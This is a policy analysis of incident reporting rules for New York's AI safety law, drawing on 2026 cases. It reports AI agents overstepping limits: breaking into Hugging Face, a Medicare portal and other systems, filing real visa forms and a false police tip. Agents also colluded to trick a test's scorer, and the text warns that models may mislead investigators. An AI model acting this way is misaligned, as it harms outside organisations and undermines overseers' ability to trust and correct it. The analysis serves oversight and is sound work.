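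DIGIT would need to draft the duty carefully, because the Act's penalties and protections refer to particular kinds of report. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident "as required by section" 1422, and a duty created under section 1429 would not fit that wording. Penalties also apply to a failure to transmit a document required under the Act, so DIGIT should frame the new duty as a duty to transmit a document. The exemption from public-records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a report of a lesser event might not qualify.

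Some changes require legislation. LawAI recommends attaching the duty to the developer so that it covers dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models. A duty to maintain detection systems would also need legislation, because DIGIT can require only reporting and publication.

California may change its definition first. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments to existing law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. The new definition may still leave out some cyber incidents, since Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to capture every such incident at an AI company. New York's lawmakers rewrote their own Act to match California's, and if California's definition changes, DIGIT will have a strong reason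 to recommend that they match it again.

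## What a follow-up report should contain

A follow-up report should cover more than the four items in the initial report, which leave out most of what a regulator or another company could use.

If OpenAI had filed only an initial report on the Hugging Face breach, DIGIT would have known little more than that something serious had happened. It would not have known that one of the models had gone on sale about a day earlier, that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for the test, or that some staff had seen the agents passing messages in May. Each fact calls for a different response: customers might limit what the released model can access, other companies might check their own test environments, and OpenAI's managers would want to know why the warning went no further. A field belongs in the follow-up report if somebody could act on the answer, and ten fields meet that standard.

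### The model and what it did

The report should begin with the model and its exact version. A product name is too vague, because a company may run many versions of a model before it releases one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models during tests, one of them by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A hospital that uses the released version would want to know whether that version has the same fault. DIGIT would use the version identifier to connect separate reports about one model. DIGIT should also ask how much computing went into training, since that determines whether the Act applies.

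The follow-up report should also say whether the incident happened in a test, in everyday internal work or in a public release. The initial report has only one line on internal use, which does not distinguish a safety test from routine programming. If the incident happened in a test, the developer should name whoever built and ran it. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. DIGIT could warn other developers that buy tests from that partner, since they most need to know.

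The sequence of events should state when the incident began, when it ended and when the developer learned of it, with the main steps in between. These details are most useful to organisations whose systems an agent entered. A company told only of "unauthorised access in July" has to search a month of logs, but if it also has the hours and internet addresses involved, it can go directly to the relevant entries. DIGIT would look at the gap between the start of the incident and its discovery.

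A field for harm and people affected should cover injuries, money, data, interrupted services and the work the incident caused for outsiders, which is easy to forget. For example, in July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (ABC News, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Nobody was hurt and no computer was damaged, but a false lead can waste detectives' time and point them at an innocent person. If the developer believes there was no harm, it should say so and explain how it knows. It should also list whom it has told about the incident, so that DIGIT can see whether anyone affected still hasn't been told.

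### The limits, the discovery and the earlier warnings

The developer should describe what the agent could technically do, what its instructions allowed, and which safeguards were on. These can differ greatly between incidents that look alike. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two sets of events in which Claude models acted without authority on the live internet. In the first, a configuration error in a third party's test environment gave the models internet access. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 that access. The models ran without their normal cybersecurity safeguards both times.

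A report that mentioned only "a model without safeguards, on the internet, during a test" would fit both cases, but they need different remedies. An engineer should check the network after the configuration error, whereas the testers in the British case should consider narrower access or closer supervision. DIGIT also needs this field because officials must know which protections were running to tell whether a large developer followed its own framework.

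The developer should then explain how it detected the incident and how thoroughly it looked for others. Anthropic's account of its four break-ins is a good example. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did) and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Those contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious.

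An outsider can use these numbers to judge how likely it is that more incidents remain hidden. The statement "we found no further cases" is not enough, because it could describe either search. Over many reports, legislators would also learn whether companies usually find their own incidents or hear about them from the victims, which would help them decide whether the law should require monitoring.

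The report should have a separate field for earlier warnings, because a developer that writes only about the incident may leave them out. The developer should list alerts, complaints, failed attempts by an agent to do the same thing, and anything staff noticed, and name who received the information. In the Hugging Face case, this field would have contained the messages of late May and might have been the most useful part of the report. Companies will also find it the most uncomfortable part to write, because it may show that someone could have prevented the harm. If developers also send DIGIT a periodic list of near misses, they can refer to its entries here.

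### Causes, repairs and what nobody knows yet

The cause field should separate the event that set off the incident from the conditions that let it grow. In the four break-ins, the configuration error let the models reach real computers, but it does not explain why they attacked them. Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. A developer that read only about the configuration error would fix its network but might never test its own models for either problem.

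The developer should also write down who investigated and what each conclusion rests on. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the New York, California and Illinois laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report. If the developer's explanation depends on what the model wrote about its own motives, the developer should disclose that. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo responding to New York's law, warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem.

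The developer should give dates for its corrective steps and mark which ones are temporary, to distinguish a measure like switching off internet access for a month from a lasting fix like rebuilding a test environment. DIGIT would use the dates to check later whether the developer did what it promised. Other companies will read about these steps for ideas, if DIGIT can share them. The developer should also record what it has done for the people affected.

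Last, the developer should list what it still does not know, what would settle each point and when it expects an answer, so that DIGIT knows when to ask again. Marking a conclusion as provisional also puts the developer in a better position under the Act's ban on misleading statements if that conclusion turns out to be wrong.

### How the list compares with existing models

The closest precedent is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code undertakes to report nine things about a serious incident:

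- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the people affected;
- the chain of events;
- the model;
- the available material on the model's part in the incident;
- the company's response;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do;
- a root cause analysis, including the outputs and inputs involved and any failure of the safeguards;
- related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

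Most of the ten fields are there in some form. For example, earlier warnings correspond roughly to the patterns from monitoring, and the cause analysis covers safeguards. Signatories must also record what they do not yet know and may adjust the level of detail to the severity of the incident, and both ideas are worth copying.

The Code has no separate items for the setting or for how the company detected the incident. Leaving out the setting makes sense in a system built around models on the EU market, but New York's law also covers models used only inside the company. The Code does ask for the company's recommendations to the authorities, which the ten fields lack. New York should add a line for these under corrective steps, because a developer may be the first to realise that hospitals need a warning or that other laboratories use the same faulty software. With that addition, a company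 that had written a full report for Brussels would have to add only a few paragraphs for DIGIT.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, proposes an adverse-event reporting system like those for medicines and aircraft, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Its motto is "trust but verify", so some answers on the form must be ones an outsider can check. "The agent behaved unexpectedly" is impossible to verify, but with a time, a version number and the name of the affected service, DIGIT can compare the developer's account with a complaint from the public, which the RAISE Act lets anyone submit.

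Aviation shows how much such comparisons can add. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, which estimated that 91% of them reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Staff of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had filed.

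Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven choices: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has developed, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after the report arrives. These choices concern the system as a whole more than the wording of a form.

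The report should state the stage the risk reached. In Wei and Heim's terms, a badly configured test network is a hazard. It becomes a situation once it is exposed to the outside world, for instance when someone runs an agent on it. If the agent then does something that could have caused harm but did not, that is a near miss, and if harm follows, it is a harm event. Anonymity matters more for staff than for the company, whose identity DIGIT must know. The report can refer to "the engineer on duty" instead of naming the person, and people may speak more freely to their employer's investigators as a result.

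The policy goal causes the most difficulty. A reporting system can aim at learning, so that others avoid the same accident, or at accountability, so that those responsible face consequences. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because the two tend to require opposite designs. New York's follow-up report would serve both. DIGIT wants a frank account of the earlier warnings so that the industry can learn from them, but the attorney general might want the same account as evidence of a violation.

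They suggest building separate systems, each with one goal. A new office with few staff may not be able to do that soon, but it can at least split the form into two parts. The model, setting, sequence, safeguards and harm are mostly matters of record that the company would have to disclose in any serious inquiry. The cause, earlier warnings and remaining uncertainty require judgement and candour, and legal protection would make the most difference for these fields.

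### Deciding which reports to read first

Officials must also decide how quickly to act on each report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats this triage as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It argues that the state should ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also argues that a law like SB 53 exists largely to produce evidence, because governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait.

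A follow-up report does not need every available detail, and triage helps to show which fields must come first. DIGIT could sort most reports by whether the incident is still going on, whether anyone has been hurt, whether the same model or test environment is in use elsewhere, and whether a working safeguard failed or was switched off. A report of stolen weights would take priority even if nobody had yet been hurt, because the incident continues for as long as the thieves hold a copy. A report about an agent that strayed onto a public website during a test, and that the company has since shut down, could wait a week.

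The follow-up report should give these answers on its first page, though ideally DIGIT would already have them from optional questions in the initial report. DIGIT should also revise its first ranking when the follow-up report arrives, since an incident that looked small may have a cause that many companies share.

### A worked example: the visa applications

The incident in which Anthropic's AI agent filed visa applications is a good test of the form because it was real, fairly minor and widely reported. Anthropic disclosed it in October 2026 along with several others. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of behaviour it had found, but does not name the organisations involved. The numbers come from a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches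 spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Further details appear in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), an article on a trade news site, and in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Filled in from these accounts, the form looks like this:

| Field | What the accounts provide | Answered? |
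|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A "testing" model, which Cross calls non-frontier; no name or version | Mostly blank |
| Setting | A test in which the model had to complete a practice version of a government form | Yes |
| Sequence of events | One application in May and 19 in August, through the public form; no exact dates | Partly |
| Harm and people affected | The department processed none of the applications and found no compromise of its systems; nothing on whose details the model entered | Partly |
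| Permissions and safeguards | The model could reach the live web; nothing on its instructions or on any block against submitting real forms | Partly |
| Detection | Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, through an internal audit that began in July | Partly |
| Earlier warnings | Nothing on whether anyone noticed the application in May | Blank |
| Cause | The practice page failed to load, or the model closed it | Partly |
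| Corrective steps | Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations and notified the agencies and the White House | Yes, for the short term |
| Remaining uncertainty | Anthropic refers to the cases it has identified "to date"; nothing on how widely it searched for this behaviour | Mostly blank |

The public can learn roughly what happened and that it did little damage, but not much about why, which is the most frustrating gap. The accounts leave open whether the practice page failed to load or the model closed it itself before going to the real site. In the first case, Anthropic had a faulty test and a model that was too persistent. In the second, the model abandoned the exercise it had been given, which is stranger and more worrying.

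The missing information about earlier warnings matters almost as much. The model filed one real application in May and 19 more in August. The company has a problem with how staff pass on information if someone saw the first application and did nothing, or with its monitoring if nobody saw it. Whose details the model used could also change the assessment of harm, since an application in a real person's name might cause that person trouble later.

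Anthropic said it withheld names and some details at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons not to publish a government website's flaws, but weaker reasons not to give the model's version, and they would be little reason not to send DIGIT a confidential report. Anthropic also judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, and the State Department's account supports that for the visa applications.

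New York's current law would not require a report of the event, even if it happened again after the law takes effect. The event caused no injury or large-scale damage, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the model deceived Anthropic. If Cross is right that the model was not a frontier model, the Act would not cover the event even if the applications had caused serious harm.

If New York adopted a wider rule, requiring a full report whenever an agent left the environment its developer had confined it to, the missing entry on permissions could decide whether Anthropic had to file one. Anthropic could argue that it had not confined the model, since the model had web access. DIGIT could reply that the task was limited to a practice form. Officials would need the model's instructions to settle the argument.

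### Will a longer form just produce boilerplate?

If a report asks ten open questions, a company's lawyers tend to answer each with a careful paragraph that commits the company to nothing. For example, "We maintain robust safeguards and have taken steps to strengthen them" would technically answer two of the fields. DIGIT might then receive longer reports without learning more, while the engineers who understand the incident spend their time reviewing drafts.

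The risk of stock answers is real, but it depends more on which questions are asked than on how many. A company can answer "Describe your safeguards" with stock text, but it can't reuse its answer to "Which safeguards were off, who decided this, and when?" for a different incident. Anthropic's numbers for its transcript searches are useful for the same reason. Specific answers are also riskier to fake, because a court could readily find that a company had switched off a safeguard it claimed was on, but would struggle to find that the word "robust" was false.

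DIGIT could also keep the form short for small events by asking for the first-page answers in every case and the full cause analysis only after serious incidents. MedWatch, the American system for reporting problems with medicines, is a partial precedent. Wei and Heim describe it as one main system with different formats for different kinds of reporter, and DIGIT could vary the format by severity as well. It should allow "not known" as an answer to any question, provided the company explains what it has done to find out, so that developers are not pushed to guess.

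Some boilerplate will survive all this, especially under earlier warnings, where a frank answer could cost money. Better drafting alone cannot remove that incentive.

### Comparing reports without common standards

Matias and Zhang argue, more fundamentally, that transparency will be unreliable until someone develops standards for reporting AI incidents and analysing them afterwards, since none exist. Their summary of the RAISE Act's requirements still includes regular audits, which the 2026 text dropped, but this does not affect their argument. If one company calls an agent's behaviour a "sandbox escape", another calls it a "configuration issue" and a third counts every failed attempt separately, DIGIT's annual totals will mean very little.

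A follow-up report should use fixed lists where the possible answers are already clear. Developers could tick boxes for the setting, the type of harm, the stage the risk had reached and how the incident was detected, with space for an explanation. DIGIT could then count, for example, how many incidents began in tests and how many of those the developer found for itself. The federal definitions of October 2026 provide common wording for control incidents and near misses, and New York could ask developers to state whether an event meets them, whatever its status under the Act.

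Causes are much harder to standardise. Wei and Heim observe that the investigation and analysis of AI incidents remain immature, so a fixed list of causes written now would probably be wrong in places. What Anthropic calls "recklessness", for example, may or may not be what another company would call over-persistence. For the first few years DIGIT should ask for a written explanation, let the developer suggest a category, and revise the categories as reports accumulate. Standards for accident analysis have to be based on detailed descriptions of accidents, so DIGIT should not wait for the standards before collecting the descriptions.

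The memo also calls for strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, and for infrastructure that makes reporting easier. The standards can begin with two lines on the form stating who carried out the analysis and who paid for it. Making reporting easier depends partly on other governments, because a developer that must describe one incident in three formats for New York, California and the EU will spend effort on reformatting that could have gone into the investigation.

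California's form may change soon. The recommendations on incident reporting that Governor Newsom ordered were due by 16 November (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Two days after that date, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). DIGIT has not yet proposed its own form, so it can still agree with California on a common core of fields and add only the questions that New York's law requires.

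## When each report should be due

New York gives a developer 72 hours to file its initial report but sets no deadline for a fuller one. A rule on follow-up reports needs to specify a number of days and when the count starts, and the starting point often matters more than the number of days.

### Where a deadline can start

Months can pass between when an incident happens, when someone at the company notices it, when the company decides that it meets the legal definition, and when the company tells somebody. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in one minor case, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

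Each possible starting point for the deadline has a weakness. If the deadline runs from the event, it will often expire before the company knows there is anything to report. If it runs from detection, a company that rarely checks its logs will detect few events and so owe few reports. If it runs from the company's decision that the event qualifies, the company has a reason to delay that decision.

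The company also has two audiences, the state and whoever the incident affected. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people often confuse incident reporting with incident response, although they serve different purposes. If an AI agent has entered a hospital's server, the hospital needs to know which server and at what hour, the same day if possible, so that it can shut the agent out. DIGIT is less directly involved in the emergency and can usually wait a few days.

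### The existing deadlines

| Rule | Deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, initial report | 72 hours | A determination that a critical safety incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| SB 53, initial report | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| Both state laws, urgent alert | 24 hours | Discovery that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
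| EU Code, initial report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved |
| EU Code, interim reports | At least every four weeks | The initial report, while the incident is unresolved |
| EU Code, final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) joins its two starting points with "or", which creates a small ambiguity about which one counts. It should be the earlier one, because a company normally believes that something has happened before it formally decides so, and the reasonable-belief wording would otherwise add almost nothing. But a developer that took three weeks to make its determination could argue that its 72 hours began only then. DIGIT could settle this with one sentence in a rule implementing the Act.

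The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations over the Act. That is a little surprising, since anyone who knows the basic facts could write the four required items in an hour. But a company may still be unsure on the third day whether the event qualifies, and under a reasonable-belief standard it can't wait until it is sure.

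The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They have ten days to report a death. The Code's text, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for breaches of fundamental rights. The deadline may be shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death because a breach can still be spreading. The AI policy organisation ALLAI (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion of the model's role is enough to require a report.

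Of the three timetables, only the Code's continues after the first report. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, which must repair the harm where possible and also assess and mitigate the related systemic risks.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

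According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later.

Suppose that all three regimes applied and that the tip was a reportable incident under each. Suppose also that Anthropic had a reasonable belief as soon as it found the tip, and told the regulators on the day it told the police. New York's deadline would have passed on 1 October, six days before the notice. The 15-day limits in California and the EU would have run until 13 October, so Anthropic would have met both. The 24-hour limit would never have started, because the tip put nobody in imminent danger.

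The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", but Anthropic would have met the reporting deadlines under two of the three regimes six days early.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian case was more serious, and OpenAI took longer to report it. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures. On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

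Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during the review of old activity that followed the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

On the same assumptions as before, the two cases compare like this:

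| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 19 June |
| Detection | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, 54 days later |
| Notice to the organisation affected | 7 October, 9 days after detection | 10 September, 29 days after detection |
| New York, 72 hours | Due 1 October, missed by 6 days | Due 15 August, missed by 26 days |
| California, 15 days | Due 13 October, met | Due 27 August, missed by 14 days |
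| Either state, 24 hours | Never started | Never started |
| EU Code, initial report | Due 13 October (15 days), met | Due 17 August (5 days), missed by 24 days |

The delays in the last column are minimums, because OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August. If OpenAI had filed under the Code on 17 August, its first interim report would have been due by 14 September, the day Services Australia's staff began checking whether the vulnerability was real.

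Part of that delay arose after OpenAI sent its email. The company used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email. A deadline that a company can meet just by sending an email would not have shortened this part of the delay.

The two state laws also do not generally require a developer to tell the organisation it has harmed. OpenAI could have met either state's deadline by reporting to the state, without telling Services Australia. DIGIT may pass reports to other government bodies, but it does not have to.

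### Finding incidents sooner

A rule requiring notice within an hour of detection would have shortened the 81-day delay in Philadelphia by about nine days and, if OpenAI found the breach on 12 August, the 83-day delay in Australia by 29. For the rest of the time, as far as the public record shows, neither the developer nor anyone else knew about the incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the portal breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

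The simplest remedy is to ask for two more dates. New York's initial report must give the date of the incident, but not the date the company noticed it or the date it formed a reasonable belief that one had occurred. DIGIT therefore can't tell from the four required items whether a report arrived on time. With the extra dates, it could check the deadline and, over several years, tell legislators how long detection usually takes. But it should not treat a long gap between incident and detection as a violation in itself, because that would discourage companies from searching for incidents.

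Monitoring would shorten the gap directly. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission reasons that providers need to track early signs of an incident continuously, because those signs are often scattered or overwritten by the time the provider learns of it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that the Code also has signatories watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a clear way to report. Those sources would not have revealed the tip or the portal breach, but they could have helped in July, when Hugging Face published its disclosure four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

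Someone also has to read the internal records. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone collected network logs from the test environments behind the company's earlier break-ins, and who was responsible for reviewing them. DIGIT can't order a company to monitor its agents, but it could require each large developer to answer both questions every quarter. If a developer promises a weekly review of network logs in its published framework, it must carry out that review.

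Searches of old logs found more incidents in 2026 than any other method, including both incidents discussed here, but they are expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, and by early October it had notified more than 100 organisations. A month at that rate costs $15 million, or 3% of annual revenue for a company just above the Act's $500 million threshold, though a company that size would probably have far fewer logs to search. A quarterly search of a sample, with a full search after any serious discovery, would be more reasonable, provided the developer still has the logs. DIGIT could encourage this by requiring developers to report when they last searched and how much of their logs they covered.

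### Early reports and accurate ones

OpenAI's delay after detection was deliberate. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

A later report can still be wrong, even though the usual argument for waiting is that it improves accuracy. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after its own staff had documented the breach, and said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces that statement, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email was therefore wrong on the point that mattered most to the agency's security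 staff, who would want to change any exposed password at once.

Reporting quickly has drawbacks too. Anthropic says it used a quicker method for its first search of transcripts partly because it wanted to disclose incidents fast, and that search missed the January break-in. False alarms would also waste other people's time. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to check OpenAI's notice, and they would have done the same if it had been mistaken.

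An early report is worth having only if the developer must later correct it. New York requires a report within 72 hours but no later correction, so DIGIT could be left with the earliest and least reliable version of events. If a state will receive only one report, California's 15-day deadline would probably produce a better one.

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents "immediately", as Hoefer recounts. That word sets no specific deadline, so a company can't tell when its report is late.

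### What cybersecurity rules do

Cybersecurity regulators have faced the same trade-off for years, and most of them require a quick notice followed by updates. The closest example is in DIGIT's own department, the Department of Financial Services. Its cybersecurity regulation, as amended in November 2023, requires banks and insurers to notify the department within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. They must then keep the department informed of material changes and new information. DIGIT could adopt this update requirement almost word for word.

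The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to report a data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. They may supply the details in phases and must explain any delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours, which suggests that companies still find even a well-established 72-hour deadline difficult.

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also calls for a first report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, followed by prompt supplementary reports. These duties depend on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The statute is therefore more useful here for its wording than as evidence of how such deadlines work in practice.

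Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. To keep slow deliberation from delaying disclosure, the rule also requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. New York could use the same phrase for a developer's determination.

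### A staged schedule

A workable timetable for New York would keep the two deadlines already in the Act and add three:

- Within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger to life, the developer alerts an authority that can act. The purpose is to prevent injury, so the alert should not wait for any analysis.
- Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, it files the initial report and notifies every affected organisation it can identify. Three days is enough to establish the basic facts, and those organisations need time to change passwords and save their own records.
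- Within 15 days of the same moment, it sends a first update on whether the incident is over, who else may be affected and whether anything in the initial report was wrong. California's report is due at about this time, so one document could serve both states.
- Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, it sends a further update. This matches the EU's interval and gives investigators time to make progress between reports. If nothing has changed, one line is enough.
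- Within 60 days of resolution, and in any case within 120 days of the initial report, it files the full follow-up report.

Recent practice suggests that a 60-day deadline is realistic. OpenAI published its full technical report on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, 37 days after staff made the connection. Anthropic published its assessment of its models' break-ins 41 days after first disclosing them. Both companies have large staffs, so DIGIT should be able to extend the deadline for a smaller developer that asks in writing and explains what work remains.

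The 120-day limit exists because the developer largely controls when an incident counts as resolved. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous tendency could take many months, and under the EU's definition the final report might not be due until the developer finished retraining. With the limit, the developer would report what it knew at 120 days and list the open questions.

The rule should require companies to message a security contact at each affected organisation, and to try again if nobody acknowledges the message within a day. The Code also lets a company cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first, and New York should adopt the same rule. OpenAI's review found activity on the websites of at least four Australian public bodies, and separate timetables for each would have caused much repetition.

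The statute sets the 24-hour and 72-hour limits, so DIGIT can't change them. It would have to use section 1429 to add the later stages and the notice to affected organisations. DIGIT can also let developers meet an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of New York's, provided they send DIGIT copies at the same time. This option covers only the reporting duties already in section 1422, so a developer that used it would still have to send New York the updates and the final report.

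## Preserving evidence and establishing the cause

In August, Anthropic discovered its model's January 2026 break-in only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted its test records after 90 days, the January transcripts would have been gone. A follow-up report likewise depends on records the developer made before it had reason to think they would matter.

Five kinds of record answer most questions about cause:

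- Agent logs show what each agent did, in what order and when.
- The exact model version lets engineers repeat the task and see whether the behaviour recurs.
- A record of permissions shows which systems and tools the agent could reach that day. Engineers may have changed the settings since.
- Prompts show what the developer told the agent to do.
- Monitoring alerts, including those that nobody acted on, show what the company could have known and who received the warning.

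Prompts, permissions and version labels take up little space, so a company could keep them for years. Transcripts take up far more, but a year would be a sensible minimum for those from tests and internal use, since the January break-in took about seven months to find. Transcripts of conversations with the public raise privacy problems, so a developer could keep them for a shorter time unless it suspected an incident.

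### The federal practices

The US government's advice on this subject is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance that also defines a control incident. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Hoefer lists what the agencies recommend once something has gone wrong.

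The developer should start by preserving evidence, copying the logs before anyone repairs or restarts anything and keeping them in a tamper-resistant form that the agent cannot alter. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, recommends chain-of-custody instructions for affected systems and data, so that a company can later show who handled them. The federal agencies also advise developers to use single-use infrastructure where possible, which stops agents from leaving notes for one another. But discarding a machine also discards any logs stored only on it, so the developer should send the logs elsewhere while the agent is still running.

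Next, the developer turns the logs into a timeline of the agent's actions. It can then look for root causes, though In-Q-Tel warns that finding them can take weeks in systems this complicated. The guidebook therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan, written before deployment, to follow in the meantime.

The developer then writes an after-action report on what happened, how its staff responded and what should change. A developer that does this properly will already have most of the material for a follow-up report to DIGIT.

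Finally, the developer should strengthen its controls before running the agents again. After OpenAI's agents crashed a server in July, the company restored the service without removing the cause, and the agents were soon back on the internet. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

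The agencies have left a standard severity score for future work, so each company must decide how thoroughly to investigate a small incident. In New York, the practices would bind a large frontier developer only if it promised in its published framework to follow them.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, is an unusually detailed example of what an investigation can find. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

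OpenAI gave the investigators around 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had used. The investigators also questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

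On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that the set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result. An investigator limited to the planned two days would have published a weaker account, perhaps without knowing it.

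The findings changed the public understanding of how many agents were involved in the incident and why they broke in. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, not 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a security test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* recounts. METR concluded that they mainly did so to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the prescribed way, a flaw they had not intended.

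This affects the remedy, because a company that thought its agents wanted the answers would restrict access to them, whereas METR's account suggests checking the test for impossible tasks. But faulty tasks explain only part of what happened. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

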